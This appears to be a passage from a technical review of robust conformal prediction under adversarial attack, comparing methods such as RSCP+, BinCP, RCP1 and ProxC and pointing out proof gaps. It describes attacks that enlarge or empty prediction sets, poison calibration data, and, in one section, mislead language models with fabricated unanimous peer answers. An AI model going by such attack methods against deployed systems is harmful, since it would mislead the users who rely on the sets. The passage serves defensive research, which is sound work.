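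In both theorems, the floor is computed from the same calibration images that set the threshold. The coverage in the theorem is a fixed number, because it is a probability over all possible calibration sets, but the floor changes with the calibration set. If the true coverage under attack is 80%, one calibration set might give a floor of 78% and another 83%, and the second floor is false. The proof by Gendler and colleagues relies on a lemma that holds only for a level chosen before seeing the data, and here the data determine the level.

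A separate audit set corrects this error. Once the calibration set is fixed, so are the threshold and the coverage, and the audit images are independent of both. The binomial limit then accounts for random variation in which images are drawn. The error affects only the claims about how far unprotected coverage can fall, not the robust sets of RSCP+ or CAS, whose proofs don't use these theorems.

### Who gets smaller sets?

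Papers on weight-based guarantees and papers on randomized smoothing each report smaller prediction sets than the other approach at small perturbation radii. The table lists their comparisons, all at a 90% coverage target. BinCP counts the noisy copies of an image on which a label passes the score threshold. RCP1, a later smoothing method, needs one forward pass per image, on a noisy copy, and guarantees coverage on average over the noise.

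| Comparison | Radius r | Network for the weight-based method | Network and passes for smoothing | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeary and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | four layers, no noise in training | same network, 1,024 passes | VRCP 4.5, RSCP+ with PTT 8.4 |
| Massena and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | constrained, 10.7 million parameters | same network, 1,024 passes | lip-rcp 1.89, CAS 2.30 |
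| Massena and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.02 | constrained, convolutional | ResNet-50, 1,024 passes | lip-rcp 111, CAS 1,000 |
| Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | VRCP's published result | ResNet-110 trained with noise, 2,000 passes | BinCP half of VRCP |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | about 0.02 to 0.03 | published results of VRCP and lip-rcp | denoiser and vision transformer, one pass | RCP1 smaller than both |

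The tests by Jeary and colleagues and by Massena and colleagues put smoothing at a disadvantage. When both methods ran on the same network, it had not been trained on noisy images. Massena and colleagues also set σ to 2r without tuning it, and say a better value might have improved CAS. They did try a ResNet-110 trained with noise on CIFAR-10, but with only 64 passes, and every set contained all ten labels. They mention BinCP as independent work but do not test it.

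The smoothing papers have the opposite fault, because they compare their results with numbers copied from the other papers, which used different networks. RCP1's pipeline combines a 50-million-parameter denoiser with a transformer that is 97.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, while one of the constrained networks in the lip-rcp paper is 72.6% accurate. The more accurate classifier would probably give smaller sets under almost any method.

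BinCP's advantage over VRCP is harder to explain by accuracy, because the noise-trained ResNet-110 is about 77% accurate after smoothing at σ = 0.25 and VRCP's small network is 76.5% accurate. Tighter bounds and training with noise are likelier reasons.

On CIFAR-10, the evidence favours smoothing on set size if the network was trained with noise and the user has enough compute for the passes. Even CAS, with 2,000 passes and σ = 0.12, averaged 1.58 labels at r = 0.06 in tests by Zargarbashi and Bojchevski. Lip-rcp averaged 1.72 and 1.89 labels at r = 0.03, but needed only one pass. The ImageNet result is less conclusive. Both groups of researchers found that CAS fails there, but BinCP was designed to fix that failure, and neither group has compared BinCP with lip-rcp on ImageNet.

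No comparison of smoothing and lip-rcp has trained the best possible network for each method while keeping the radius, coverage target, calibration set and total computation the same. Using one network for both is unfair because smoothing needs a network trained on noisy inputs and lip-rcp needs one with constrained weights.

Evidence at larger radii comes from a related task, certifying a single label. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues reported figures for ImageNet at r = 0.14, seven times the radius in the lip-rcp test. Smoothing with 2,000 passes gave a correct and provably stable label for 56% of images. A 2023 method by Hu and colleagues, which works from the weights and needs one pass, did so for 35%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different architectures. Massena and colleagues left for future work whether lip-rcp's sets stay useful at the radii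 common in smoothing papers, such as 0.25.

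## Attacks aimed at the prediction set, 2023–2026

Robust coverage protects against losing the true label. An attacker can also harm the user by adding so many labels that the set becomes useless, by shrinking it to one wrong label that looks like a confident answer, or by corrupting the calibration data used to build every later set. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) classify attacks that raise reported uncertainty as threats to availability, because people stop using a system that is always unsure. They classify attacks that lower it as threats to integrity, because people then trust answers they should have checked.

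### Removing the true label

Ordinary prediction sets lost most of their coverage in the first tests under attack. One response is to attack the calibration images as well. If the defender alters them the same way the attacker will alter the test images, the calibration and test images are exchangeable again, and the counting argument gives the target coverage. This method needs only one forward pass per test image and no noise.

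The weakness is that the defender has to guess the attack, and a better attack may find lower scores than the guessed one. CAS and the calibration version of VRCP also use lowered calibration scores, but they compute a proven lower limit for each one.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, measured coverage when the calibration and test attacks differ in strength. They altered the calibration images with a single gradient step that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, or 16/255 in a second series, and varied the strength of the test attack. For a 90% target, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of test strengths around the calibration strength. A stronger calibration attack raised coverage at every test strength. Their theory predicts that a stronger calibration attack shifts this range upward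 without changing its width, but in the experiments the range also widened.

An owner who expects attacks up to a certain strength could therefore calibrate near that strength. But Qian and Xing used only single-step attacks, which are weaker than multi-step attacks.

Changing the type of attack can matter more than changing its strength. In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) studied language models that classify network traffic, where the attacker controls some features, such as packet counts and durations. Calibrating on randomly altered traffic restored coverage against random alterations of the same kind, but an attacker who could query the model's score for the true label still cut coverage by up to 19 percentage points. Li's remedy is to score only features that the attacker cannot influence. This gives exact coverage,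 and none of 180 attack attempts changed the model's input, but it lowers accuracy by 7 to 14 points. The remedy doesn't work for images when the attacker can alter every pixel.

*Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2024) treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game. The defender trains a specialised network for each known type of attack and combines the networks. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers and a colleague acknowledge that existing training methods of this sort are limited to specific attacks.

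### Full coverage with useless sets

The sets can be worthless even when the defender guesses the attack correctly. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) attacked both calibration and test images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested RSCP, the APS score, and RAPS, a variant of APS that discourages large sets. For APS and RAPS, the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, a standard limit in research on attacks. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, this allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74, about 14 times the radius in RSCP's main CIFAR tests.

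Coverage held for all three methods, but the sets contained nearly every label. On unaltered images, the same networks produced sets averaging 1.03 labels for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100. The networks were trained in the ordinary way, and the attack pushed the true label towards the bottom of their rankings, so the threshold fell low enough to admit almost every label.

The RSCP result is less informative because RSCP needs a network trained on noisy images. With such a network, Yan and colleagues got CIFAR-10 sets averaging 5.8 labels at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the same radius Liu and colleagues used. That is still poor, but it excludes some labels.

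### Adversarial training can enlarge sets

Liu and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction under such attacks needs adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Qian and Xing likewise found that adversarial training gave much smaller prediction sets than ordinary training on all four of their datasets.

However, a network that is more accurate under attack doesn't always give smaller sets. Liu and colleagues compared basic adversarial training with two later refinements, TRADES and MART. The table gives their results for the APS score with a 90% target. The attack was AutoAttack, a widely used combination of attacks, with a budget of 8/255. Caltech-256 contains photographs of everyday objects, and CUB-200 photographs of birds.

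| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10 | 100 | 257 | 200 |
| Accuracy, basic | 47.8% | 24.9% | 43.4% | 23.3% |
| Accuracy, TRADES | 50.5% | 26.3% | 43.7% | 22.3% |
| Accuracy, MART | 48.7% | 27.4% | 44.6% | 24.0% |
| Average set size, basic | 2.54 | 14.3 | 23.7 | 17.8 |
| Average set size, TRADES | 2.49 | 12.2 | 22.8 | 22.3 |
| Average set size, MART | 3.07 | 15.3 | 28.9 | 25.0 |

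On every dataset, MART was more accurate than basic training but produced larger sets. Slightly higher coverage explains part of the increase. In Liu and colleagues' results, TRADES enlarged the sets only on CUB-200 and made them slightly smaller on the other three datasets, although they write that it also substantially enlarges sets.

Accuracy measures only how often the true label ranks first, but set size also depends on how far down it ranks on the other images and how evenly the network spreads its probability. Liu and colleagues tried two changes to the training loss. One penalises evenly spread predictions. The other gives more weight to images whose true label ranks near the top but not first, because the network may be unable to learn harder ones. With basic adversarial training, this weighting reduced the average set size from 14.3 labels to 11.6 on CIFAR-100 and from 23.7 to 18.5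 on Caltech-256, but only from 2.54 to 2.50 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell somewhat, which matters less to a user who sees only the set.

### An attack on set size

Most attacks in these tests try to make the top label wrong. Bao and colleagues designed one for set size instead, called OPSA (optimal size attack). For a changed image x̃ with true label y, OPSA maximises

Σ_k 1 / ( 1 + e^(−(f_k(x̃) − f_y(x̃))/T) ),

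where f_k is the network's output for label k and T sets how sharp the count is. When T is small, the sum roughly counts the labels that outrank the true one. The attacker needs the true label but not the defender's threshold or coverage target. Lifting other labels above the true one also endangers coverage, so OPSA serves both aims.

The matching defence, OPSA-AT, trains the network on images altered by OPSA. Like robust conformal training (RCT), it simulates conformal prediction within each batch and trains the network to produce small sets that contain the true label. The paper's loss formula has a sign error. Minimising it as written would push the true label out of the set, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign.

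Bao and colleagues tested networks trained with six kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 64-class training portion of mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The table gives average set sizes for four of the six, with a 90% coverage target and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Both attacks ran for ten steps. PGD is projected gradient descent, the attack used in the earliest tests.

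| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, OPSA | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, OPSA | mini-ImageNet, PGD | mini-ImageNet, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On PGD attacks | 4.46 | 4.50 | 38.2 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| TRADES | 3.96 | 4.02 | 32.1 | 32.3 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| MART | 5.19 | 5.40 | 35.2 | 35.4 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| OPSA-AT | 3.24 | 3.11 | 33.9 | 32.1 | 27.4 | 27.6 |

Against the first three networks, OPSA enlarged the sets by only 0.6% to 4% more than PGD did, so an attacker using PGD, a standard tool, does almost as well. Liu and colleagues found the same with an attack that spreads predictions as evenly as possible. On CIFAR-100, that attack and PGD both produced sets of 23.8 labels.

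AutoAttack lowers accuracy more than PGD does but enlarges prediction sets less. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on single-step attacks, Bao and colleagues measured 24% accuracy and an average set size of 5.8 labels under AutoAttack, compared with 30% and 7.1 labels under PGD. This is probably because AutoAttack can stop once the top label is wrong, which may leave the true label in second place. PGD keeps pushing the true label further down the ranking. The set sizes in the earlier table come from AutoAttack, so they understate how large the sets would be under an attack aimed at set size.

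OPSA-AT clearly helped on CIFAR-10, where its sets averaged 3.1 labels under the OPSA attack, compared with 4.0 for TRADES. On CIFAR-100 the two were almost equal, and TRADES gave smaller sets under PGD. OPSA-AT also took about five times as long to train as TRADES. The CIFAR-10 comparison makes OPSA-AT look better than it otherwise would, because the network trained on PGD attacks was only 48% accurate on clean images, whereas Liu and colleagues reached 90% with basic adversarial training of a larger, pretrained network. Their sets averaged 2.54 labels under AutoAttack, close to the 2.36 from OPSA-AT, although the two groups used different scores.

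Both groups also attacked the calibration images, so the reported set sizes also reflect the defender's lower threshold. If the defender calibrates on clean images and uses plain probabilities as scores, the attacker can enlarge the set less. In the vehicle example, the threshold is 0.31, so no attack on the image can produce a set of more than three labels, and the greater danger is that the set loses the true label.

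### Shrinking the set to a wrong answer

A prediction set with one label looks like a confident answer. Ledda and colleagues showed that an attacker can easily create false confidence, though they attacked other measures of uncertainty, not prediction sets. They tested Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units on each forward pass, and deep ensembles, which combine separately trained networks. Both methods run several versions of a network and measure how much the outputs disagree.

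Their most effective attack pushes all the versions towards the label they already predict. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, it left accuracy unchanged but cut the variance between versions to about 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout and 10⁻⁶ for an ensemble of five. The ensemble was less robust than the dropout networks, despite its good reputation.

They also mixed CIFAR-10 images with images of classes that the network had never learned. Without an attack, the uncertainty measures ranked the unfamiliar images as more uncertain. The strongest attacks on the unfamiliar images reversed this ranking. Prediction sets are similarly limited because they can only contain classes the network has learned, so they can't include the true label of an unfamiliar object. The robust coverage guarantee doesn't apply to such objects, since it assumes that the clean image comes from the same distribution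 as the calibration images.

Ordinary attacks don't always lower reported uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports that a landmine classifier's uncertainty rose when standard attacks fooled it, which would alert an operator. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tests CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reports that attacks of only 1/255 lowered both accuracy and uncertainty on most of 16 datasets. For Bayesian networks, which, like MC dropout, average over many versions of a model, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that uncertainty was easier to raise than to lower.

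A rise in uncertainty under ordinary attacks is a weak basis for detecting them. Ledda and colleagues describe a detector based on dropout variance that caught 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 images with 1% false alarms. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that also lowered the variance and evaded the detector 98% of the time, although it needed much larger changes to the images. The same weakness affects Gendler and colleagues' suggestion to run RSCP only when a detector finds an attack.

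The clearest measurements on prediction sets come from language models. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated models on multiple-choice questions they answered alone, then showed them messages in which other supposed models all gave the same wrong answer. None of the robust methods covers this attack, because it isn't a bounded change to an input. Coverage fell to 74%, against a target of 90%. When the messages changed the leading answer from right to wrong, the set shrank to a single wrong answer in 12% of cases for a pool of four models and in 71% for the largest single model. A system that asks a person for help only when the set has several labels would have acted on those wrong answers.

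An attacker can also hide the damage by attacking only some inputs. Hu and Su attacked only the 10% of questions on which the models were least confident, without using the correct answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%. Raising the coverage target to 95% reduced the share of sets consisting of one wrong answer from 12% to 2%, but the average set under attack grew from 2.4 to 3.3 of the four options.

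### What smoothing guarantees about size

The smoothing bound limits how much an attacker can change a set in either direction. In RSCP, an attack within radius r moves t(x, y), the averaged probability on the Φ⁻¹ scale, by at most r/σ. The set includes every label for which t(x̃, y) ≥ q − r/σ.

If t(x, y) ≥ q on the clean image, the label must be in the set on the attacked image. Conversely, a label in the attacked image's set has t(x̃, y) ≥ q − r/σ, and the attack can have raised it by at most r/σ, so t(x, y) ≥ q − 2r/σ. Together these give

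{ y : t(x, y) ≥ q } ⊆ C_r(x̃) ⊆ { y : t(x, y) ≥ q − 2r/σ }.

The attacked image's set therefore contains the clean image's set at the original threshold, and it lies within the clean image's set at a threshold loosened by 2r/σ. The defender loosens the threshold by r/σ to allow for attacks, and the attack can shift the scores by up to another r/σ.

With a threshold of 0.30 on the averaged probability and r/σ = 0.5, the outer threshold is

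Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.30) − 1 ) ≈ 0.064.

An attacker can get a label into the set only if its averaged probability on the clean image is at least about 0.064. No more than 15 labels can meet this threshold, even on ImageNet. In the earlier example, the averages were truck 0.48, car 0.27, bus 0.17, van 0.05 and tractor 0.03. No attack within the radius can remove truck from the set or add van or tractor.

An attack might shrink the set {car, bus, truck} to {truck}. If the vehicle is a car, the new set is a confident wrong answer. Smoothing rules this out only when the true label reaches the original threshold on the clean image, which happens for at least 90% of images on average.

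The same argument works for other methods that use one allowance for every image. For BinCP, with a required share of 60% and r/σ = 0.5, an attacker can add only labels that pass on at least 23% of the clean image's noisy copies. For lip-rcp, an attacker can add only labels whose raw output on the clean image is within 2r of the threshold.

All these smoothing figures assume exact averages. With RSCP+ and 10,000 noisy copies, the two margins lower the final threshold to 0.122, and chance variation in the noise could raise a label's estimate by another 0.019. The 0.064 then falls to about 0.039, with a 0.1% chance of error for any one label. With 256 copies the limit disappears, because at this threshold RSCP+ returns every label anyway.

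Robust coverage alone does not limit the size of the prediction set. A method could return one label for a clean image and every label for an altered one and still satisfy the definition. The limit comes from the smoothness of the score, so it has to be proved separately for each method.

### Tampering with the calibration data

Altered calibration data can move the threshold in either direction. Li, Chen and colleagues presented attacks of this kind at ICML 2024, and *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) cites them as evidence that such attacks can make sets overly large or empty. CAS guarantees coverage when an attacker modifies calibration images, but not when the attacker adds or deletes them.

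Scholten and Günnemann account for all of these changes and for false labels. They also require more of a prediction set than coverage on average. A set is coverage reliable if tampering can't remove any label from it, and size reliable if tampering can't add one.

The method divides the calibration images into separate parts, computes a threshold from each, and takes a majority vote among the resulting prediction sets on every label. Each image's pixel values alone determine its part, so adding or deleting one image affects only one part. With 22 parts and a 90% target, a label needs at least 18 votes to be included. If an attacker corrupts four parts, a label with all 22 votes still has 18 and stays in, but with five corrupted parts it could drop out. Adding a label that has no votes is much harder, because the attacker would need to corrupt 18 parts.

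On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 calibration images, more than 93% of sets were coverage reliable against four changes to the calibration data, and more than 87% were size reliable against 15 changes. The sets were still small, averaging 0.94 labels.

The claim that voting keeps 90% coverage on clean data is flawed because the calculation behind the 18 votes treats the 22 sets as independent. All 22 are for the same test image, so if the image is hard, many of them can miss the true label at once. The theorem allows parts as small as nine images. With 22 parts of that size and continuous scores, average coverage would be about 84%. The experiment used parts of about 45 images and measured 90.2%, so the problem did not appear there.

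Tampering with the training data is harder to resist, because it changes the scores as well as the threshold. Scholten and Günnemann train 100 networks on separate parts of the training data and use their votes as the score. With this method, only about 34% of sets were coverage reliable against four changed training examples, and the average set grew to 3.2 labels. Each test image also needs a forward pass through all 100 networks. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) cites EnCP, another ensemble method with guarantees against poisoning, which Yang, Li and colleagues presented at a 2026 security conference.

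## Guarantees from one forward pass, 2025–2026

BinCP needs about 150 forward passes per image because it estimates, for every label, the share of noisy copies that pass its threshold. In 2025 Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski introduced RCP1, a smoothing method that does not need this estimate and runs the network once, on a single noisy copy of each image. RCP1 bounds the overall coverage rate rather than each image's score. Its guarantee is weaker than BinCP's because it holds on average over the noise.

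### One noisy copy and a stricter target

The user adds one fresh draw of Gaussian noise to each calibration image and records the true label's score on the noisy copy. The threshold comes from these scores as in split conformal prediction, but for a higher coverage than the target:

1−α′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1−α) + r/σ ).

A new image also gets one draw of noise, and its prediction set contains every label whose score on the noisy copy reaches the threshold.

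For a 90% target and r/σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.282. Adding 0.5 gives 1.782, and Φ(1.782) is 0.963, so the user calibrates for 96.3% coverage. Coverage then stays at or above 90% under any attack within the radius. Calibrating for only 90% would still guarantee at least 78.3% coverage under such an attack, whereas attacks cut the coverage of ordinary sets to about 30%.

The stricter level requires more calibration data. For a 99% target at r/σ = 0.5, the user has to calibrate for about 99.76%. The threshold must then lie among the lowest 0.24% of scores, which is possible only with at least about 420 calibration images. The table gives the required level and the smallest possible calibration set for other cases.

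| r/σ | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 90%, 9 images | 95%, 19 images | 99%, 99 images |
| 0.5 | 96.3%, 26 images | 98.4%, 62 images | 99.76%, about 420 images |
| 1 | 98.9%, 88 images | 99.6%, 244 images | 99.96%, about 2,300 images |
| 2 | 99.95%, about 1,900 images | 99.99%, about 7,500 images | 99.999%, about 130,000 images |

With fewer calibration images than this, every prediction set contains every label. With exactly this many, the threshold is the lowest calibration score, which a single unusual image can bring close to zero. A useful threshold therefore usually requires several times as many images. RSCP+ and BinCP avoid this problem because they account for the attack in the score and leave the coverage level almost unchanged.

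### Why a bound on the average is enough

Fix the threshold and take a clean test image with true label y. Let p be the probability, over the noise, that y enters the set. It might be 0.99 for a clear photograph of a truck and 0.6 for a blurred one. RCP1 never finds out what p is for any image, and its proof doesn't need to know:

1. Every image gets its own noise from the same distribution, so the noisy test image is exchangeable with the noisy calibration images. By the counting argument, p averages at least 1−α′ over calibration sets and clean test examples.
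2. On each noisy copy, y is either in the set or not, so the smoothing bound for events applies. For any x̃ within distance r, the probability is at least g(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
3. Average coverage under attack is therefore at least the average of g(p).
4. Because g is convex, the average of g(p) is at least g of the average of p.
5. Because g is increasing, that value is at least g(1−α′), which equals 1−α.

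Convexity matters in step 4 because the smoothing bound applies to each image separately, while calibration controls only an average over images. Suppose the average of p is 0.963 and r/σ is 0.5. If p is 0.963 for every image, an attack can lower each one to 0.90. If p is 1 for half of the images and 0.926 for the others, the lower limits are 1 and 0.828, which average 0.914. Any spread in p between images raises the average lower limit, so equal values are the worst case. If g curved the other way, the user would need to know how p varies between images, which would take many passes per image to find out.

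For Gaussian noise, g is convex because its slope, exp(z·r/σ − r²/2σ²) with z = Φ⁻¹(p), increases with p. The RCP1 proof also covers other kinds of noise. In general, the worst-case lower bound is the maximum of a family of straight lines in p, so it is convex.

RCP1 never estimates an average over noise, so it needs no sample correction and can work with one forward pass when BinCP with 30 passes returns nearly every label.

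The smoothing bound also limits how often an attacker can add a wrong label. If the prediction set includes "goldfish" for 1% of noisy copies of a clean truck image, then at r/σ = 0.5 it includes "goldfish" for at most 3.4% of noisy copies of the attacked image.

### Set sizes and running times

The table compares average set sizes on CIFAR-10 for a 90% target, using a ResNet-110 and σ = 0.5. The columns for up to 200 passes come from the RCP1 experiments, and the last column from the original BinCP tests.

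| Radius r | RCP1, 1 pass | BinCP, 60 passes | BinCP, 100 passes | BinCP, 200 passes | BinCP, 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.12 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.18 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.37 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.50 | 5.3 | 10 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.4 | 4.3 |

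Overall, RCP1's sets are about the same size as BinCP's with 64 to 128 passes, but at r = 0.06 they are smaller than BinCP's even with 200 passes. With 2,000 passes, BinCP's sets are smaller than RCP1's at every radius, by 0.3 labels at r = 0.06 and by almost two at r = 0.5.

The ten labels at r = 0.75 come from a shortage of calibration images. At that radius, which is 1.5σ, a 90% target requires at least 369 calibration images, and the experiment had about 205. The same shortage explains why RCP1 returned all ten labels at σ = 0.25 and r = 0.37. The size of the calibration set therefore affects the final performance at large radii, although the RCP1 paper states that it doesn't.

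On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and σ = 0.5, RCP1's sets averaged 14 labels at r = 0.06, 34 at r = 0.25 and 98 at r = 0.5. At r = 0.25, 29% of the sets had five labels or fewer. At the same radius and noise level, but with a different calibration set, Yan and colleagues found that RSCP+ with PTT averaged 59 labels with 256 passes and 20 with 512. One pass therefore does about as well as several hundred did in 2024, though sets averaging 34 labels are still large.

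A single pass also makes large networks practical. Using a large pipeline that combines a diffusion denoiser and a vision transformer, RCP1 processes 5,000 ImageNet images in under 3 minutes on an Nvidia H100. BinCP takes nearly 6 hours because it needs 128 passes to produce similar sets.

RCP1's advantage is smaller if BinCP is allowed to use a smaller network. The logged running times imply about 30 passes per second for the large pipeline and about 4,800 for the ResNet-50, so RCP1's single pass on the large pipeline takes about as long as 160 BinCP passes on the ResNet-50. The RCP1 paper describes its method as needing considerably less computation than that, which these timings don't support. But on the same network, RCP1 is always faster, by a factor equal to the number of passes BinCP uses.

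RCP1 also extends to tasks without a single true label. In street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, for example, the user may want a mask that covers every pixel showing a pedestrian, and the error is the share of those pixels that the mask misses. Conformal risk control, a generalisation of conformal prediction, picks a threshold that keeps the average error below a limit. RCP1 makes this robust by calibrating for a lower limit. At r = 0.06 and σ = 0.25, a limit of 15% is lowered to about 10%. Robustness enlarged the pedestrian mask from 19% of the image to 25%, and the car mask from 8% to 11%.

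### What the average over noise gives up

BinCP's 90% guarantee means that, for at least nine in ten images, no attack within the radius can remove the true label from the prediction set, apart from a small reserved chance of unlucky noise. RCP1's 90% guarantee would also hold if an attacker could make the true label drop out one time in ten on every image. For one attack on a random image, the two guarantees give the same coverage. But an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly can wait for an unlucky draw. If the label stays in the set with probability 0.9 on each submission, it has a 65% chance of dropping out at least once in ten submissions.

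RCP1, like RSCP+, needs noise that the attacker doesn't know in advance. If a device adds the same stored noise pattern to every image and an attacker learns it, the system is effectively an ordinary network with a fixed offset, and the smoothing bound gives no protection. BinCP loses its guarantee too, but the attacker must fool many noisy copies at once, which is probably harder.

RCP1's set sizes also fluctuated considerably more across repeated runs on the same CIFAR-10 images than those of BinCP with 150 passes. One run might give {truck} and the next {truck, car, bus}. An operator can't rerun the method and keep the smallest set, because that selects the runs most likely to omit the true label.

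Coverage also varies with the choice of calibration images. With 205 images, a 90% target and r/σ = 0.5, clean coverage averages 96.6% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If a device's calibration set gives clean coverage one standard deviation below the mean, or 95.3%, the bound guarantees only 88% coverage under attack.

### Coverage under random changes

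The first step of RCP1's proof alone guarantees coverage when random noise is the only change to the image. Ghosh and colleagues proposed this weaker guarantee in 2023 and called it probabilistically robust coverage. RCP1 then uses the smoothing bound to extend the guarantee to deliberate attacks.

Their method, aPRCP, takes a quantile of quantiles. For each calibration image, it draws 128 random changes within the radius and scores the true label on each altered copy. It then finds the score that a chosen share of the copies reach, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the images have a value at least that high. The two shares multiply. If 95% of images keep the true label on at least 94.7% of their altered copies, the overall coverage is at least

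0.95 × 0.947 = 0.90.

If the user demands 100% of the changes and 90% of the images, the definition becomes ordinary robust coverage. But 128 random draws can't establish robust coverage, because they will almost never include the worst change in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

The main experiments with random changes don't quite meet the theorem's conditions for 90% coverage. Ghosh and colleagues fixed the share of changes at 90%, so multiplying it by the share of images could give 90% only if the threshold admitted every image, which would mean returning every label. In their appendix, the share of images ranges from 90% to 99%, which guarantees coverage of between 81% and 89%. Measured coverage still stayed close to the 90% target.

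A simpler way to get the average guarantee is to alter each calibration image once, at random, and run split conformal prediction on the results. If the test image undergoes the same kind of random change, it is exchangeable with them, and coverage is at least 90% with one draw per image instead of 128. The quantile of quantiles also limits the share of images on which many of the changes cause failures.

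None of this protects against an adversary who chooses the change. Ghosh and colleagues allow the random changes in use to differ from those in calibration, and they lower the threshold by an amount that depends on the difference between the two distributions. Their proof requires this difference to be the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. An attacker who always picks the single worst change makes that gap equal to 1, and the correction then requires more than 100% coverage.

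They also tested aPRCP on attacked images, where coverage came within two percentage points of the target and the sets were more than ten labels smaller than RSCP's on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These results are empirical and don't guarantee coverage. The test used the attack that Salman and colleagues designed for smoothed classifiers, but aPRCP uses the network's plain output, so attacking that output directly might well do more damage.

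### ProxC, a cheap check for single predictions

In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues, the three researchers who developed RCP1, applied the idea of averaging to a different task. Their method, ProxC (short for proxy certificate), returns a single label and decides whether to approve it as stable, meaning that no input change within the radius could alter the prediction. A stable label can still be incorrect. The full smoothing check that ProxC replaces takes 2,000 passes per image, 50 to choose the label by majority vote and 1,950 to test its stability.

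ProxC requires the full check only on the calibration images, which need no labels. The user records whether each image passes, then makes one more noisy copy of it and records the probability that the network gives to the predicted label. High probabilities tend to go with stable predictions, so a threshold λ on this probability can replace the full check. The user picks the lowest λ for which few enough images pass the threshold but fail the full check.

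"Few enough" again means a stricter level than the target. To keep false approvals under attack below 5% at r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the user calibrates for

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28 ) = 0.027.

With 500 calibration images, at most 12 may pass the cheap test after failing the full check.

A false approval requires the attack to change the prediction, which no attack within the radius can do if the clean image would pass the full check. False approvals can therefore come only from clean images that would fail the full check, and calibration limits how often the quick test approves those. An attack can raise the approval probability for such an image from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). Because this upper bound is concave, the average stays within the limit, as it does with RCP1's convex lower bound.

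The proof has a gap because it treats the fast test as a fixed function of the noisy image. In the published algorithm, the test uses the probability of the label that won the vote, and an attack that changes the prediction also changes that label. Suppose truck wins on 60% of an image's noisy copies, each time with probability 0.5, and car wins on the other 40% with probability 0.95. If λ is 0.8, truck never passes, so calibration counts this image as harmless. At r/σ = 0.28, an attack could raise car's share of the copies to 51%. Car can then win the vote, and the fast test approves it about half the time. Calibrating on the highest probability of any label would close the gap, but the test would approve fewer predictions. The gap did no visible harm in tests on attacked CIFAR-10 images, where the average rate of false approvals stayed below 5% at every radius.

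The table shows the results for ImageNet at r = 0.14, with a ResNet-50 and σ = 0.5.

| | Images approved | Approved without passing the full check | Passes for the check | Passes in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing check | 70.06% | – | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 2.29% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, then the full check if it rejects | 72.35% | 2.29% | 779 on average | 829 on average |

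ProxC alone approves about 14 percentage points fewer images than the full check and cuts the total number of passes by a factor of 39. The check takes one pass, but choosing the label still takes 50, so ProxC is not strictly a single-pass method. It approved a correct label for 48.5% of images, compared with 56.1% for the full check. LipNeXt, a 2026 network with two billion parameters and a bounded Lipschitz constant, reaches 41.2% in one pass, and its guarantee holds for each input individually.

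In fallback mode, ProxC runs the full check on every image that the quick test rejects. This keeps all the approvals of the full check and adds the 2.29% that only the quick test approves. The average of 829 passes is probably too low, because it is based on the quick test rejecting 39.9% of images, while an approval rate of 56.11% means that it rejects 43.9%. The corrected average is about 907 passes, a reduction of 55% instead of 59%.

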